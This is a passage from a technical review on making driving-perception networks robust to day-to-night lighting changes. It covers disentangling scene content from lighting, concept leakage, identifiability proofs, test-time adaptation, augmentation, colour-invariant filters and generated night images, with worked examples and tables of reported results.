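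Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, who trained two concept units to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5. They then showed the network all the other digits, and a classifier using only the two concept values could tell even digits from odd ones significantly better than chance. Adding more labels for 4 and 5 doesn't prevent this leakage. Marconato and colleagues explain that it arises when some factors vary in the training data, others stay nearly fixed, and the two groups are statistically dependent. In that case, the more accurately a unit follows its own factor, the more information it carries about the fixed ones.

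An engineer should try to remove the leaks that show up within a lighting pair, such as the wheel unit's drop from 0.95 to 0.80. Not all of these leaks need fixing. The output of a unit that counts cars perfectly also correlates with the time of day, because night traffic is thinner, but it stays the same within a lighting pair.

GlanceNets have nearly the same layout as Plebe and Da Lio's partitioned network. Some units represent concepts and feed the prediction, while the rest are used only to reconstruct the image. Marconato and colleagues set two conditions for calling a unit interpretable. The unit must stay constant when its scene factor does, even if other factors change, and it must rise or fall steadily as its factor changes. The first condition implies that a car unit has a stability score of 0 under any lighting change.

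To protect against leakage, the network checks each image at the time of use. It stores a typical latent vector for each class and rejects an image if its latent vector is too far from all of them or if the decoder reconstructs it poorly. A network trained on the digits 4 and 5 can reject a 3 or an 8 this way. A driving network trained in daylight would probably reject most night images. These rejections would be a useful warning that the concept values are unreliable, but the car would still have to drive in those conditions.

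### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced concept whitening in 2020 as a replacement for a batch normalisation layer. It has two steps:

1. Subtract the average of each unit, then rescale and mix the units until each has a variance of 1 and none correlates with another.
2. Rotate the axes so that each chosen axis responds as strongly as possible, on average, to example photographs of its concept.

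A rotation keeps the variances at 1 and the correlations at 0, so it does not undo the whitening.

How well this removes lighting depends on the example photographs. Suppose the whitened space has one direction for cars (+1 with a car, −1 without) and one for daylight (+1 at noon, −1 at dusk), and all four combinations are equally common in the training data. The engineer supplies example photographs of cars, seven in eight of them taken at noon. Their average is 1 along the car direction and 0.75 along the daylight direction. The rotation aligns the car axis with this average, which gives the axis a weight of 0.8 for cars and 0.6 for daylight. The car unit's value therefore falls by 1.2 from noon to dusk, and its stability score is 1.44, even though it correlates with no other unit.

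Giving daylight its own axis only partly fixes this. If the engineer adds noon photographs, half of them with cars, the best rotation for both concepts together still leaves the car axis with a daylight weight of about 0.35 and a score of 0.49. Taking half of the car photographs at dusk brings the weight and the score to 0. Marconato and colleagues also point out that, in this family of methods, making concepts perpendicular to one another does not keep out features that have no clear meaning.

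### Content and appearance from lighting pairs

A lighting pair shows the network directly what should stay the same. The encoder divides the latent vector of an image x into a content part c and an appearance part a, and does the same for the other image x′, which gives c′ and a′. A decoder D redraws an image from one content part and one appearance part. A typical loss is

L = ‖D(c, a) − x‖² + ‖D(c′, a′) − x′‖² + β (‖D(c, a′) − x′‖² + ‖D(c′, a) − x‖²) + γ ‖c − c′‖²

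The unweighted terms measure how well the decoder reconstructs each image from its own content and appearance parts. The β terms swap the appearance parts, so the decoder must reproduce the night image from the noon image's content and the night image's appearance. The γ term penalises any difference between the two images' content parts. The loss also includes the errors of car and lane decoders that read only the content part c, which keeps c from shrinking to a constant.

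The exchange exposes a fault that ordinary reconstruction can't. Suppose the light has a strength of 100 at noon and 4 at night, a lane marking has a reflectance of 0.8 and the asphalt 0.2, and the decoder simply multiplies content by appearance. A clean encoder stores the reflectances as content and the light as appearance. A leaky encoder stores the square root of the light in the appearance part and multiplies the other square root into the content part:

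| Encoder and image | Content (marking, asphalt) | Appearance | Pixels with own appearance | Pixels with exchanged appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, noon | 0.8, 0.2 | 100 | 80, 20 | 3.2, 0.8 |
| Clean, night | 0.8, 0.2 | 4 | 3.2, 0.8 | 80, 20 |
| Leaky, noon | 8, 2 | 10 | 80, 20 | 16, 4 |
| Leaky, night | 1.6, 0.4 | 2 | 3.2, 0.8 | 16, 4 |

Both encoders reconstruct their own images perfectly. After the exchange, the clean encoder still produces the correct pixels, but the leaky one produces a street with pixel values of 16 and 4 in both cases, which is too bright for night and too dark for noon.

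Even a perfect exchange does not prove that the content part is free of lighting information. The decoder may ignore a content unit that stores the light, but a planner that uses the same units would still receive it. The γ term covers this case. Scene content can also leak into the appearance part. If the appearance part is large enough to hold a whole copy of the night image, the decoder can redraw that image without using the content part, so engineers keep the appearance part small.

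The exchange is harder with real night images than in this multiplication. Given noon content and night appearance, the decoder should draw a cone of light in front of each moving car. It can place the cones because the content part contains the cars' positions, but it cannot determine which cars have their lamps on, because the noon content lacks that information and a short appearance code has no room for it. In the reverse exchange, the decoder would have to draw a pedestrian who was hidden by darkness in the night image.

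Herau and colleagues trained a model that separates lighting from scene content to redraw driving scenes. It represents a street as soft coloured blobs in three dimensions. To describe appearance, it averages DINOv2 features over the images from all cameras and compresses them to 64 numbers, which all the blobs share. A small network uses these numbers to compute each blob's colour in the current light. It also computes a base colour, which should not depend on the light, by replacing all 64 numbers with zeros.

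Four training losses enforce the separation. The first requires the base colours of a photograph and its relit version to match. The second requires the model to reproduce the relit version. The third requires that swapping the appearance of the two images turns each into the other. The fourth requires the base colours to resemble an independent estimate of the surface colours.

Herau and colleagues tested the exchange on Waymo driving scenes and measured image quality in decibels, where a 10-decibel drop means the mean squared error is ten times larger.

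| Image to redraw | Content from the same image | Content from the other image |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 29.99 dB | 21.21 dB |
| Relit version | 27.52 dB | 23.42 dB |

The squared error is about 7.6 times as large for the original photograph when the content comes from the relit version, and about 2.6 times as large in the opposite direction. Herau and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of rendering a scene in different light. But a perfect separation would leave no gap, so the content features probably still contain some lighting information or lack some detail. Training on the exchange still helped greatly. In shorter training runs, removing that loss lowered one exchanged result from 21.84 to 14.58 decibels, which increased the squared error about fivefold.

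Separating lighting from scene content had little effect on ordinary image quality. The model scored 29.99 decibels on current frames, against 29.58 for the model it extends, and 25.83 against 25.98 on the next frame. All these scores measure image quality, so they do not show whether a detector would find the cars. During training, both images of a pair also shared the surface positions that the network estimated from the original photograph, so the experiment does not show that it would find the same geometry at dusk. One appearance code for the whole street also cannot describe a single bright patch under a lamp, and Herau and colleagues suggest codes that vary across the scene as a next step.

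### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Training with lighting pairs takes effort, so it would be convenient if an autoencoder could separate light from content on its own. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is impossible in general without further assumptions about the model or the data. A small version of the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose two independent factors produce the images: the car's position p and the light ℓ. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
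2. Define two new values, u = (p + ℓ)/√2 and v = (p − ℓ)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve.
3. Take a decoder that draws the correct images from p and ℓ. Another decoder can take u and v, calculate p and ℓ from them, and draw exactly the same images.
4. Both models match the prior and the images equally well, so no amount of unlabelled data favours the one that keeps p and ℓ apart.

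In the model that uses p and ℓ, replacing the light with an unrelated one gives the position unit a stability score of 0 and the light unit a score of 2. In the model that uses u and v, both units score 1. The training loss alone does not distinguish the two models.

Bell curves keep the example simple because rotating them changes nothing, but the proof also covers other distributions of independent factors. Locatello and colleagues trained about 12,000 models and found that the random start and the settings often mattered more for separation than the choice of method. An unsupervised model may still happen to separate lighting from scene content, for instance because its architecture favours such a solution, but without labels or pairs the engineer has no reliable way to identify that model.

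The proof doesn't cover networks that receive labels. Marconato and colleagues note that labeling even a small share of the images can make separation possible. But labels for cars alone are not enough, as concept leakage shows.

### What lighting pairs can identify

In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues identified conditions under which pairs of images are enough to separate content from appearance. In their model, a function f produces one image from content c and appearance s, and a second from the same c and a changed appearance s′. The encoder g learns to give the same output for both images while spreading its outputs as evenly as possible over a fixed range. Under these conditions, the trained encoder's output contains all of the content and none of the appearance.

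If the output depended on the appearance anywhere, some pairs would get different outputs, so if every pair agrees perfectly, the output can depend only on the content. A constant output would also agree perfectly, but spreading the outputs evenly over the range rules this out and forces the encoder to use every dimension of the content.

The guarantee covers the content part as a whole. Each unit may still mix cars with lanes, so the concept decoders have to sort them out. Most of the assumptions are also easy to break on a road:

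| Assumption | How driving data can break it |
|---|---|
| The image determines both content and appearance | Darkness hides a pedestrian, so two different scenes give the same image |
| The content is identical in both images | The second drive meets different traffic |
| Every appearance factor changes in some pairs | The simulator moves the sun but never switches on the street lamps |
| The factors vary continuously | A headlamp is either on or off |
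| The content part has the right number of units | Nobody knows how many a street needs |

The theory allows appearance to depend on content, so a shadow that follows a car is not a problem in itself. Headlights cause trouble because an engineer has to decide whether they count as appearance or content. If lit lamps count as appearance, training on the pairs makes the encoder drop them from the content part, and a module that uses information about brake lights or oncoming cars must get it elsewhere. If they count as content, the noon and night images no longer share content, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

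Training on pairs in which darkness hides a pedestrian can also make the network worse in daylight. Suppose a content unit outputs +1 when someone stands on the crossing and −1 when nobody does, and both cases are equally common. The night image is black in either case, so the encoder's best output for it is 0, and every pair has a squared difference of 1. Shrinking the noon outputs to ±0.5 cuts the difference to 0.25, so the agreement term rewards the encoder for responding less to pedestrians who are clearly visible. The engineer can avoid this by leaving such pairs out of the agreement term, or by applying the term only to objects visible in both images.

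Repeated drives carry a similar risk. The buildings stay the same between a noon drive and a night drive, but the cars may differ. If they do, an encoder trained only to produce matching features for such pairs would discard information about the cars along with the lighting, and keep only what the drives share, such as the buildings.

### Driving systems that separate the scene from its conditions

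Xing and colleagues published an early driving system of this kind, the latent unified state representation, in 2021. It trains on groups of images that share the same conditions and does not need matched pairs. Each latent vector has a part for the conditions and a general part for everything else. The network must still reconstruct two images from the same group correctly after swapping their condition parts. It also decodes one general part under two different conditions, re-encodes both results, and learns to recover the same general part from each.

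A driving policy then takes only the general part as input. Xing and colleagues trained the policy in one setting of a racing game, and later in one setting of the CARLA simulator, and found that it transferred to changed settings without more training. Grouping images is much easier than matching them, but less precise. If every night image in the data shows sparse traffic, the condition part may encode sparse traffic along with darkness.

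#### Road segmentation in changing weather

*CaRS*, a system from the WACV conference in 2026, outlines roads and vehicles as the weather changes. *CaRS* uses one attention module for features that should determine the answer and another for features that come with the weather, and it trains the two against each other. An attention module gives each part of the feature map a weight. For each step of a weather change, the loss adds a penalty of the form

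λ ‖gradient of the error with respect to the classifier‖²

The gradient is 0 when no small change to the classifier would reduce the error in that weather. Training therefore favours features for which the same classifier works best in every weather. The activations of individual units may still change with the weather, as long as the classifier can stay the same, much as the toy network could keep using a − b at dusk.

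The results use the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true road areas divided by the sum of both areas. From cloud to fog, CaRS scored 95.3%, against 91.6% for the best of five other networks. From cloud to rain, its lead was smaller, with 94.1% against 93.5%. When trained on cloud-to-rain images alone, CaRS had an intersection over union (IoU) of 37% to 60% on other weather changes. When trained on all the synthetic weather, it had a Dice score of 58% on real images from BDD100K.

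Part of this drop may come from how the synthetic data was made. An autoencoder blended images of two kinds of weather, starting from only 293 images of each kind, and a random split could put the same street in both the training and test sets. The weather changes cover sun, cloud, rain, fog and snow, but none goes from day to night, so CaRS provides only indirect evidence about lighting.

#### Predicting collisions from relations

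*CURVE* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2026) represents a street as a graph, with road users and other objects as nodes and the relations between them as links. The network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each relation. It treats a large standard deviation as a sign that the relation depends on the surroundings, including lighting and weather. It corrects such relations using a set of learned typical surroundings and removes the weakest links.

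Liang and colleagues trained it on simulated drives in clear weather and tested it on DeepAccident, another simulated dataset with varied weather.

| Network | Accuracy | Matthews correlation | Average number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS2G, the network that CURVE extends | 64.84% | 36.44 | 611 |
| CURVE | 68.13% | 35.07 | 45 |
| CURVE without the correction | 63.74% | 25.77 | – |
| CURVE without the standard deviations | 65.93% | 30.46 | – |

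The Matthews correlation, which accounts for how rare collisions are, is slightly higher for the older network. CURVE's clearer advantage is that it gets a similar result with far fewer links. The test set also has different maps and more than ten times as many pixels along each side of the image, so the figures don't isolate the effect of lighting.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this design at night. Training data with one standard kind of weather contains little variation from which the network can learn what depends on lighting. A barely visible pedestrian may also produce a large standard deviation, so the network could give less weight to a relation when a driver should pay more attention to it. Liang and colleagues say that perfectly isolating the stable factors is impossible in practice, and they do not claim to find the true causes.

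Two related methods work on pretrained image networks. *Causal-Tune* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts the features into frequencies, discards the components it classes as non-causal and converts the rest back. This raised segmentation IoU by 4.8 points in snow. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) uses high frequencies, meaning fine detail, to help separate causal from spurious features, and improves on earlier methods by 15.9 to 31.4 per cent. Sensor noise is also strongest in fine detail, so these results can't replace a test on night images.

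#### A concept bottleneck that checks detections

The most direct evidence on concepts and brightness comes from a safety monitor. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) presents a small concept bottleneck that checks each detected object. It crops the object from the image, checks for parts such as a head, a leg, a wheel or a number plate, uses them to classify the object as a person or a car, and raises an alarm if the detector's label differs.

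One version learned from ordinary colour images. The other first passes each image through a colour-invariant filter from Lengyel and colleagues, which produces an edge map that should depend little on the strength of the light. Both versions learned from the same concept labels.

| Test images | Person, ordinary | Person, filtered | Car, ordinary | Car, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
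| Altered brightness | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Altered contrast | 33.0% | 85.6% | 52.2% | 87.5% |
| Photon noise | 34.3% | 65.5% | 42.1% | 74.6% |

On unchanged images, the ordinary version recognised most of the concepts slightly better, for example heads in 93.6 per cent of cases against 93.1. Its labels did not prevent recognition from collapsing when the brightness changed. The filter provided the stability, but lowered scores on unchanged images by one or two points. It helped less against noise, because noise creates false edges.

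The size of the collapse calls for some caution. For persons, the ordinary version scored between 33 and 35.3 per cent under all nine kinds of damage, even mild ones such as image compression. Such different kinds of damage are unlikely to cause the same loss by chance, so a common cause, such as unsuitable normalisation, may explain part of the collapse. Keser and colleagues also altered brightness artificially, which does not create new shadows or lamps.

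### Whether separation improves generalisation

A network with separate parts for cars and light may still fail on combinations it has never seen. Engineers often hope that such a network, trained on buses by day and streets at night, will recognise a bus at night. Montero and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation in 2021 with autoencoders on simple shapes. They left some combinations out of the training images, for example every square on one side of the picture. The networks succeeded when only a narrow combination was missing, but failed when a whole range was missing, however well they had separated the factors. Even a decoder given the true factors as input failed.

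In a 2022 follow-up, Montero and colleagues found that the encoders also failed, placing the unseen combinations in the wrong region of the latent space. Similarly, an encoder that had learned about buses and night from other images might give a bus at night neither the content values of a bus nor the appearance values of night.

Träuble and colleagues studied 4,260 models trained on data in which two factors tend to occur together, and found that these correlations carried over into the latent spaces. For driving, this suggests that a network may encode traffic and darkness together if the roads in its night-time training images are mostly empty. Training on pairs of images, or correcting the model afterwards with a few labels, could remove the correlation.

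Dittadi and colleagues trained small predictors on latent vectors from images of a robot's workspace. Better separation correlated with better predictions on new cases when the encoder had already seen images of that kind. It mattered much less when the images were new to the encoder, as when a network trained in simulation received real photographs. An encoder trained only on daytime images is in this less favourable position when it first receives night images.

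In support of separation, van Steenkiste and colleagues found in 2019 that networks solved visual puzzles with fewer examples when the latent factors were well separated. Most of the unfavourable studies used models trained without labels or pairs, and Locatello's proof gives reason to distrust such models. A content part trained on lighting pairs might do better, but the encoder still learns only about the lights and objects that appear in those pairs, so night images are still needed.

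A driving simulator could largely settle whether separating lighting from scene content helps a network detect objects in lighting that was missing from their training images. Researchers would train two networks, one with a latent space divided into lighting and content and one without, on the same pairs of images showing a scene under different lighting. These images would include buses only by day and everything else in all lighting conditions. Both networks would then be tested on buses at dusk. If the divided network detects more of them over several training runs, the separation has helped.

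### Representing the light instead of discarding it

The car decoder works well with a content part that excludes lighting, but a planner needs information about how dark the scene is. Zhu and colleagues trained a divided representation that keeps this information. Their comparison of several divisions on ImageNet shows how much of the representation should go to lighting. The content and lighting objectives both train the shared parts.

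| Division of the representation | Accuracy, all parts | Accuracy, content part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 20.23% | – |
| One shared part for everything | 20.62% | – |
| One eighth light, seven eighths content | 21.70% | 20.55% |
| One eighth light, one eighth shared, six eighths content | 21.85% | 21.19% |
| Half light, half content | 19.36% | 14.94% |

Adding the lighting goal without reserving units for light gained only 0.4 points, about a quarter of the gain from reserving one eighth. This suggests that dividing the representation helped, beyond the effect of the extra goal. The further gain from a shared part is smaller than the standard error of about 0.4, so the argument for including one is based mainly on the physics of shadows and reflections. Giving half of the representation to light left too little room for the content. Doubling the weight of the lighting goal also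 lowered accuracy, to 19.41 per cent.

On real low-light photographs from ExDark, the benefit instead came from the content part, which alone recognised 29.9 per cent of the objects, compared with 28.9 per cent for the full representation and 28.7 per cent for an ordinary network. Adding the lighting information did not improve recognition. Representing lighting separately may still have helped by removing some of this information from the content part, although a good deal remained there. Results could differ for street scenes with headlights.

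A description of the lighting is more useful when it changes how the system processes a scene. *Seeing Roads Through Words* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) combines colour and thermal images for road segmentation and weights each according to the lighting. A thermal camera can show a warm pedestrian on an unlit road, where the colour image may contain only noise.

In a camera-only car, the engineer can connect the content and appearance parts to different modules. The car and lane decoders read only the content part, so a change in the appearance part cannot affect their maps. The module that sets the speed reads both parts, and the engineer can check that it uses them properly by swapping the appearance part. Combining noon content with a night appearance part should lower the planned speed on the same street. If the speed does not change, the planner is not using the appearance part.

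## Making features robust without dividing the latent space

Separating light from content requires a new architecture and usually paired images of the same scene under different lighting. An engineer who already has a working network can try simpler remedies first. Some leave the trained filters unchanged, others retrain the network on different images, and the most involved replace the encoder or add sensors. Each addresses only some of the reasons features change with lighting.

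### Updating the network while it drives

Recalculating the normalisation statistics needs no labels or retraining, but it addresses only one cause of instability, the use of statistics stored from daylight images. In Lengyel and colleagues' test on everyday objects, using the statistics of each test batch raised night accuracy from 48.3 to 55.6 per cent. The gain was smaller on street scenes. A segmentation network trained on daytime images had a mean IoU, averaged over classes such as road and car, of 30.6 per cent on night images from Dark Zurich, and recalculating the statistics raised it to 31.3 per cent.

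Statistics from a single frame can also suppress content. Suppose a feature is 10 on a lorry and 0 everywhere else. If the lorry covers 5 per cent of the frame, the feature's normalised value on the lorry is about 4.4. If the lorry is close and covers 80 per cent, the value is only 0.5, because the lorry dominates the average. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026), single-image statistics lowered a street segmentation network's score by 0.7 points, or by 1.4 if the network had also rehearsed stored images during training.

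Many newer networks use layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics afresh for every input and so stores none that could become outdated. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) compares several updating methods on SegFormer, a network of this kind, using ACDC's night images:

| Method | Mean IoU at night |
|---|---|
| No update | 40.3% |
| New batch statistics | 38.2% |
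| Tent | 37.5% |
| CoTTA | 42.8% |
| SVDP | 44.2% |

According to the survey, layer normalisation caused the first two losses. This would explain why new batch statistics don't help, but not why they do harm, so the network probably still contains some batch normalisation. Tent also adjusts the scale and offset in the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident, which can reinforce wrong predictions that were already confident. CoTTA trains on labels from a slowly changing copy of the network.

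Such updates take time to work. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* tests them on scenes with added noise. They did not help the planner SparseDrive in the first five frames, but by frames 31 to 35 they reversed 45.7 per cent of the increase in path error. Without a slowly changing copy of the network to steady the updates, the planner did worse in frames 21 to 25 than with no updates at all. A car entering a tunnel would therefore get little help at first. A network that keeps changing is also harder to approve for the road.

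### Editing brightness and colour during training

The simplest change to training is augmentation, in which software randomly alters the brightness, contrast and colour of each image and keeps its labels. It requires almost no extra computation and makes the model less sensitive to overall brightness and less reliant on colour. Lengyel and colleagues' ordinary classifier correctly identified 36.0 per cent of night images without augmentation and 48.3 per cent with it. Its daytime accuracy also rose slightly, from 79.0 to 80.4 per cent.

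Augmentation trains the network only to produce correct outputs, so the units' activations may still change with the lighting. The toy network could learn to rely on the difference a − b while both activations still fell at dusk. An engineer who wants steadier units has to recalculate their stability scores after training.

The edits also can't imitate local lighting. At night, headlights can make nearby asphalt brighter than lane paint farther away. Raising or lowering gain, gamma or contrast over the whole image can't produce this reversal, because it never makes the darker of two pixels the brighter one.

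Several methods therefore add local edits:

- Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *2PCNet*, add glare, blur and noise as well as brightness changes. After each edit, they may restore random rectangles of the image, which leaves it unevenly lit.
- *Cooperative Students* (2024) darkens parts of the boxes around labelled objects.
- *An experimental evaluation of Siamese Neural Networks for robot localization* (2024) draws artificial lamps and reflections on images for indoor robots.

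Training this way exposes a network to uneven brightness. But the bright rectangles are added at random, without a lamp or the shadows it would cast, so these methods only partly address the effects of new light sources.

### Filters that cancel the light

A colour-invariant input layer removes much of the lighting change before the encoder receives the image. Lengyel and colleagues built theirs in 2021 from a physical model of reflection:

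E = e × ((1 − ρ)² R + ρ)

E is the light that the camera receives from a point at one wavelength, e the light that falls on the point, R the reflectance of the material and ρ the share that the surface reflects as a highlight. For a matte surface ρ is 0, which leaves E = e × R. If the light is even across the width of the filter, the horizontal change in E is e × Rₓ, where the subscript x stands for a change from left to right. Dividing by E cancels the light:

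Eₓ / E = (e × Rₓ) / (e × R) = Rₓ / R

For a lane marking four times as bright as the asphalt, the difference divided by the average is 1.2 in any light.

The complete filter, called W, combines this ratio with two similar ones for colour:

W² = (Eₓ/E)² + (E_λx/E)² + (E_λλx/E)² + the same three terms for vertical changes

The subscript λ stands for a change across the spectrum, which the layer estimates from the red, green and blue channels. The layer then takes the logarithm of W² and rescales it, so the encoder receives a single edge map instead of three colour channels. The layer also learns the filter's width during training.

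W cancels the strength of the light but not its colour. Lengyel and colleagues also tested filters that cancel more:

| Input | Effects it cancels | Day accuracy | Night accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | None | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| W | Strength of the light | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| C | Strength and shading | 78.0% | 53.4% |
| N | Strength, shading and colour of the light | 77.4% | 52.0% |
| H | Strength, shading and highlights | 75.2% | 50.5% |

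C, N and H, the filters that cancel more lighting effects, did worse because they miss edges between weakly coloured surfaces and amplify noise in the dark. White paint on grey asphalt forms such an edge, so these three would be a poor choice for lane units.

Giving every image the same average brightness and contrast lowered accuracy to about 42 per cent at night and 63 per cent by day. On street scenes, without any night images in training, W raised the segmentation score from 34.1 to 41.6 per cent on the Nighttime Driving dataset and from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent on Dark Zurich.

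W still responds to the edge of a shadow, where the light is uneven, and it can't restore a signal lost in noise. The edge map also loses the colour of brake lights, and adding the colour channels back alongside the filter lowered performance. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024) present a successor, YOLA, in *You Only Look Around*. They train the filters together with the detector instead of fixing their form. They report significant gains in low light, but their filters also rely on the assumption that surfaces are matte.

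### Generated night images

If the network has seen too few night scenes, an engineer can turn labelled day images into night images and reuse the labels. This works only if every labelled object, such as a pedestrian, stays in place. *Seeing Objects in dark with Continual Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows earlier generators erasing vehicles, losing a distant cyclist in the dark, and adding lights all over a balcony. In *Bridging Day and Night* (2026), a detector trained with images from some generators did worse at night than one trained on day images alone.

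In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) added two losses to an image generator. One compares each patch of the day and night versions using DINOv2 features, and the other checks that a pedestrian detector still finds the same people. Training took 25,000 steps on one A100 graphics processor. They then fine-tuned two detectors on 4,266 generated images and measured the share of pedestrians missed at night, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image.

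| Extra training after daytime training | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| Generated images | 16% | 18% |
| Generated images and some real night images | 14% | 17% |
| All 4,000 real night images | 14% | 16% |

For Pedestron, the mixture of generated images and about 850 real night images matched the full real set. But the experiment has no run with those 850 images alone, so it doesn't show how much the generated images contributed.

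How realistic a generator's dark images look is a poor guide to how useful the generator is. George and colleagues measured how far real day images and generated images lay from real night images in a detector's feature space. The distance was 34.8 for the day images, 31.8 for images from the generator InstructPix2Pix and 11.3 for images from their own generator. Training on InstructPix2Pix's images raised Pedestron's miss rate to 37 per cent, even though they were slightly closer to night images than the day images were. InstructPix2Pix worked at low resolution and had not been trained on these streets, so better settings might have helped.

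Relighting models avoid some of these failures by estimating the scene before they change the light. *UniRelight* (2025) can produce several dusk and night versions of a driving scene, but it can't switch lamps on or off. *An Illumination-Robust Feature Extractor Augmented by Relightable 3D Reconstruction* (2024) first reconstructs the scene in 3D, which gives explicit control over the lighting. To use this method on street scenes, an engineer would also have to reconstruct the moving traffic.

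### Learning from unlabelled night drives

Recording night drives is much cheaper than labelling them. Most day-to-night adaptation uses two copies of a network, a teacher and a student:

1. Train the student on labelled day images and copy its weights to the teacher.
2. Let the teacher detect objects in unlabelled night images, and keep its confident detections as labels.
3. Train the student on the day images and on these labelled night images.
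4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, and repeat.

The typical failure is that errors pass back and forth between the teacher and the student. The teacher is confident where a night image resembles a day image, for instance under a bright lamp, so the student never trains on the dark parts. Kennerley and colleagues therefore also use less confident detections, with a lower weight, and shrink some night images so that the student trains on small objects.

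Kennerley and colleagues' detector reached an average precision of 46.4 on BDD100K's night images, compared with 41.1 after training on labelled day images alone. A detector trained on labelled night images scored 46.2. Kennerley and colleagues' detector also learned from the labelled day images, so the near tie doesn't mean that night labels are worthless. A detector trained on both labelled sets would give a fairer upper limit.

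*Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (March 2026) and *Ultra* (August 2026) both claim the best segmentation result on Dark Zurich's validation images, with the same mean IoU of 52.8 per cent. Both build on HRDA, an earlier adaptation method that combines views at several scales. Their scores are not comparable with the 34.5 per cent for Lengyel and colleagues' filter, which was measured on the test images.

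Training with labels doesn't remove the difficulty of night either. *LiDSeg* (2026) lists scores of 68.7 per cent in rain, 65.7 per cent in fog and 55.5 per cent at night for RefineNet, a segmentation network trained on labelled ACDC images. LiDSeg's own network, trained first on synthetic pairs of clear and degraded images and then on ACDC's labels, scored 75.1 per cent over all conditions, but night was again the hardest.

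### Matching features between day and night

The remedies so far leave the network free to move its features as long as the output is right. A feature-matching loss penalises the movement itself:

L = task error on both images + γ × mean of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²

Here g(x) and g(x′) are the encoder's vectors for the two images in a lighting pair. The loss directly addresses a training objective that lets the features encode brightness. It requires paired images but no lighting labels.

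A network can lower this loss without making its features more stable. If every unit's activation becomes ten times smaller and every weight in the next layer ten times larger, the network's output stays the same but the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. The stability scores don't change, because each unit's variance also falls to a hundredth. Dividing each unit's squared change by its variance prevents this and makes the average stability score the training loss.

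The greater risk is that the loss erases content. It covers the whole vector, so it also penalises the information about darkness that a speed controller needs and any unit that shows a pedestrian hidden in the night image. If the noon vector is treated as a fixed target, the penalty adjusts only the response to the dusk image, which reduces the pressure to weaken daytime features. The engineer can also limit the loss to some units, but that begins to divide the latent space.

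Adversarial training matches features without pairs. It trains a classifier to tell day vectors from night vectors, and trains the encoder to produce vectors that the classifier can't tell apart. *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes AdaptSegNet, an early example that applies such classifiers to both the features and the output. In Lengyel and colleagues' comparison, AdaptSegNet scored 34.5 per cent on Nighttime Driving and 30.4 on Dark Zurich, almost the same as the unadapted network's 34.1 and 30.6. An adversarial detector in Kennerley and colleagues' comparison gained only 0.2 points.

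Kennerley and colleagues object that such methods suppress features of night images to achieve invariance. For example, night streets hold fewer cars, so training for invariance pushes the encoder to distort even a correct car count, a problem that lighting pairs avoid.

Pairs can also train a network that brightens dark images before detection, and *DarkDriving* supplies real aligned pairs for this. A network trained on them improved 3D detection at night on nuScenes, even though it brightened only the front camera's images. Brightening, like raising the camera's gain, can't recover a car that the sensor never recorded.

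### Large pretrained encoders

A large pretrained encoder has learned from far more varied images than a driving dataset contains. Using one mainly addresses reliance on narrow cues of colour, texture or surroundings, and may also compensate for scarce night images. However, the car then has to run a larger network.

In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) tested whether day-to-night adaptation and related methods still help with such an encoder. They trained DINOv2 further on labelled street images and tested it on the daytime street images of Cityscapes. With one labelled dataset, it scored 77.7 per cent, and adaptation to unlabelled Cityscapes images added 2.6 points. With three labelled datasets, it scored 83.0 per cent, and adaptation lowered the score by 0.3 points.

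Those results weaken the case for adaptation when labels are plentiful and varied, but the test images include no night scenes. Adaptation was also more reliable when the labelled data was poorly suited to the task. When Englert and colleagues replaced one synthetic dataset with another, the network without adaptation lost 3.8 points, while the adapted one lost 0.7.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment with altered image styles, freezing the DINOv3 encoder protected a planner much better than training the encoder further. The frozen encoder needs a suitable adapter to turn its features into input for the planner. The planner scored 81.4 on ordinary scenes with a two-layer adapter, 84.4 with a four-layer one, and 86.6 with a four-layer one that also combined neighbouring positions. Englert and colleagues describe a compromise that trains the encoder further but adds a penalty when its features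 drift from those of the original network.

Wang and colleagues' advantage over augmentation was less consistent on NAVSIM's harder scenes, which include synthetic ones:

| Planner | Original | Trained on other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 25.2 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.1 | 29.5 | 33.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 45.4 | 46.8 | 46.7 |

For two of the planners, style augmentation did about as well as the pretrained encoder, but it requires generating altered images, which took about 960 GPU hours for the whole benchmark.

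Direct evidence on performance at night is mixed. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulated drives, the policy with BLIP-2 features lost fairly little performance from day to night. *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports drops of 21 to 32 per cent at night for segmentation networks that combine images and language. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but pretraining clearly doesn't make every network robust to darkness.

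### Sensors that record what the camera misses

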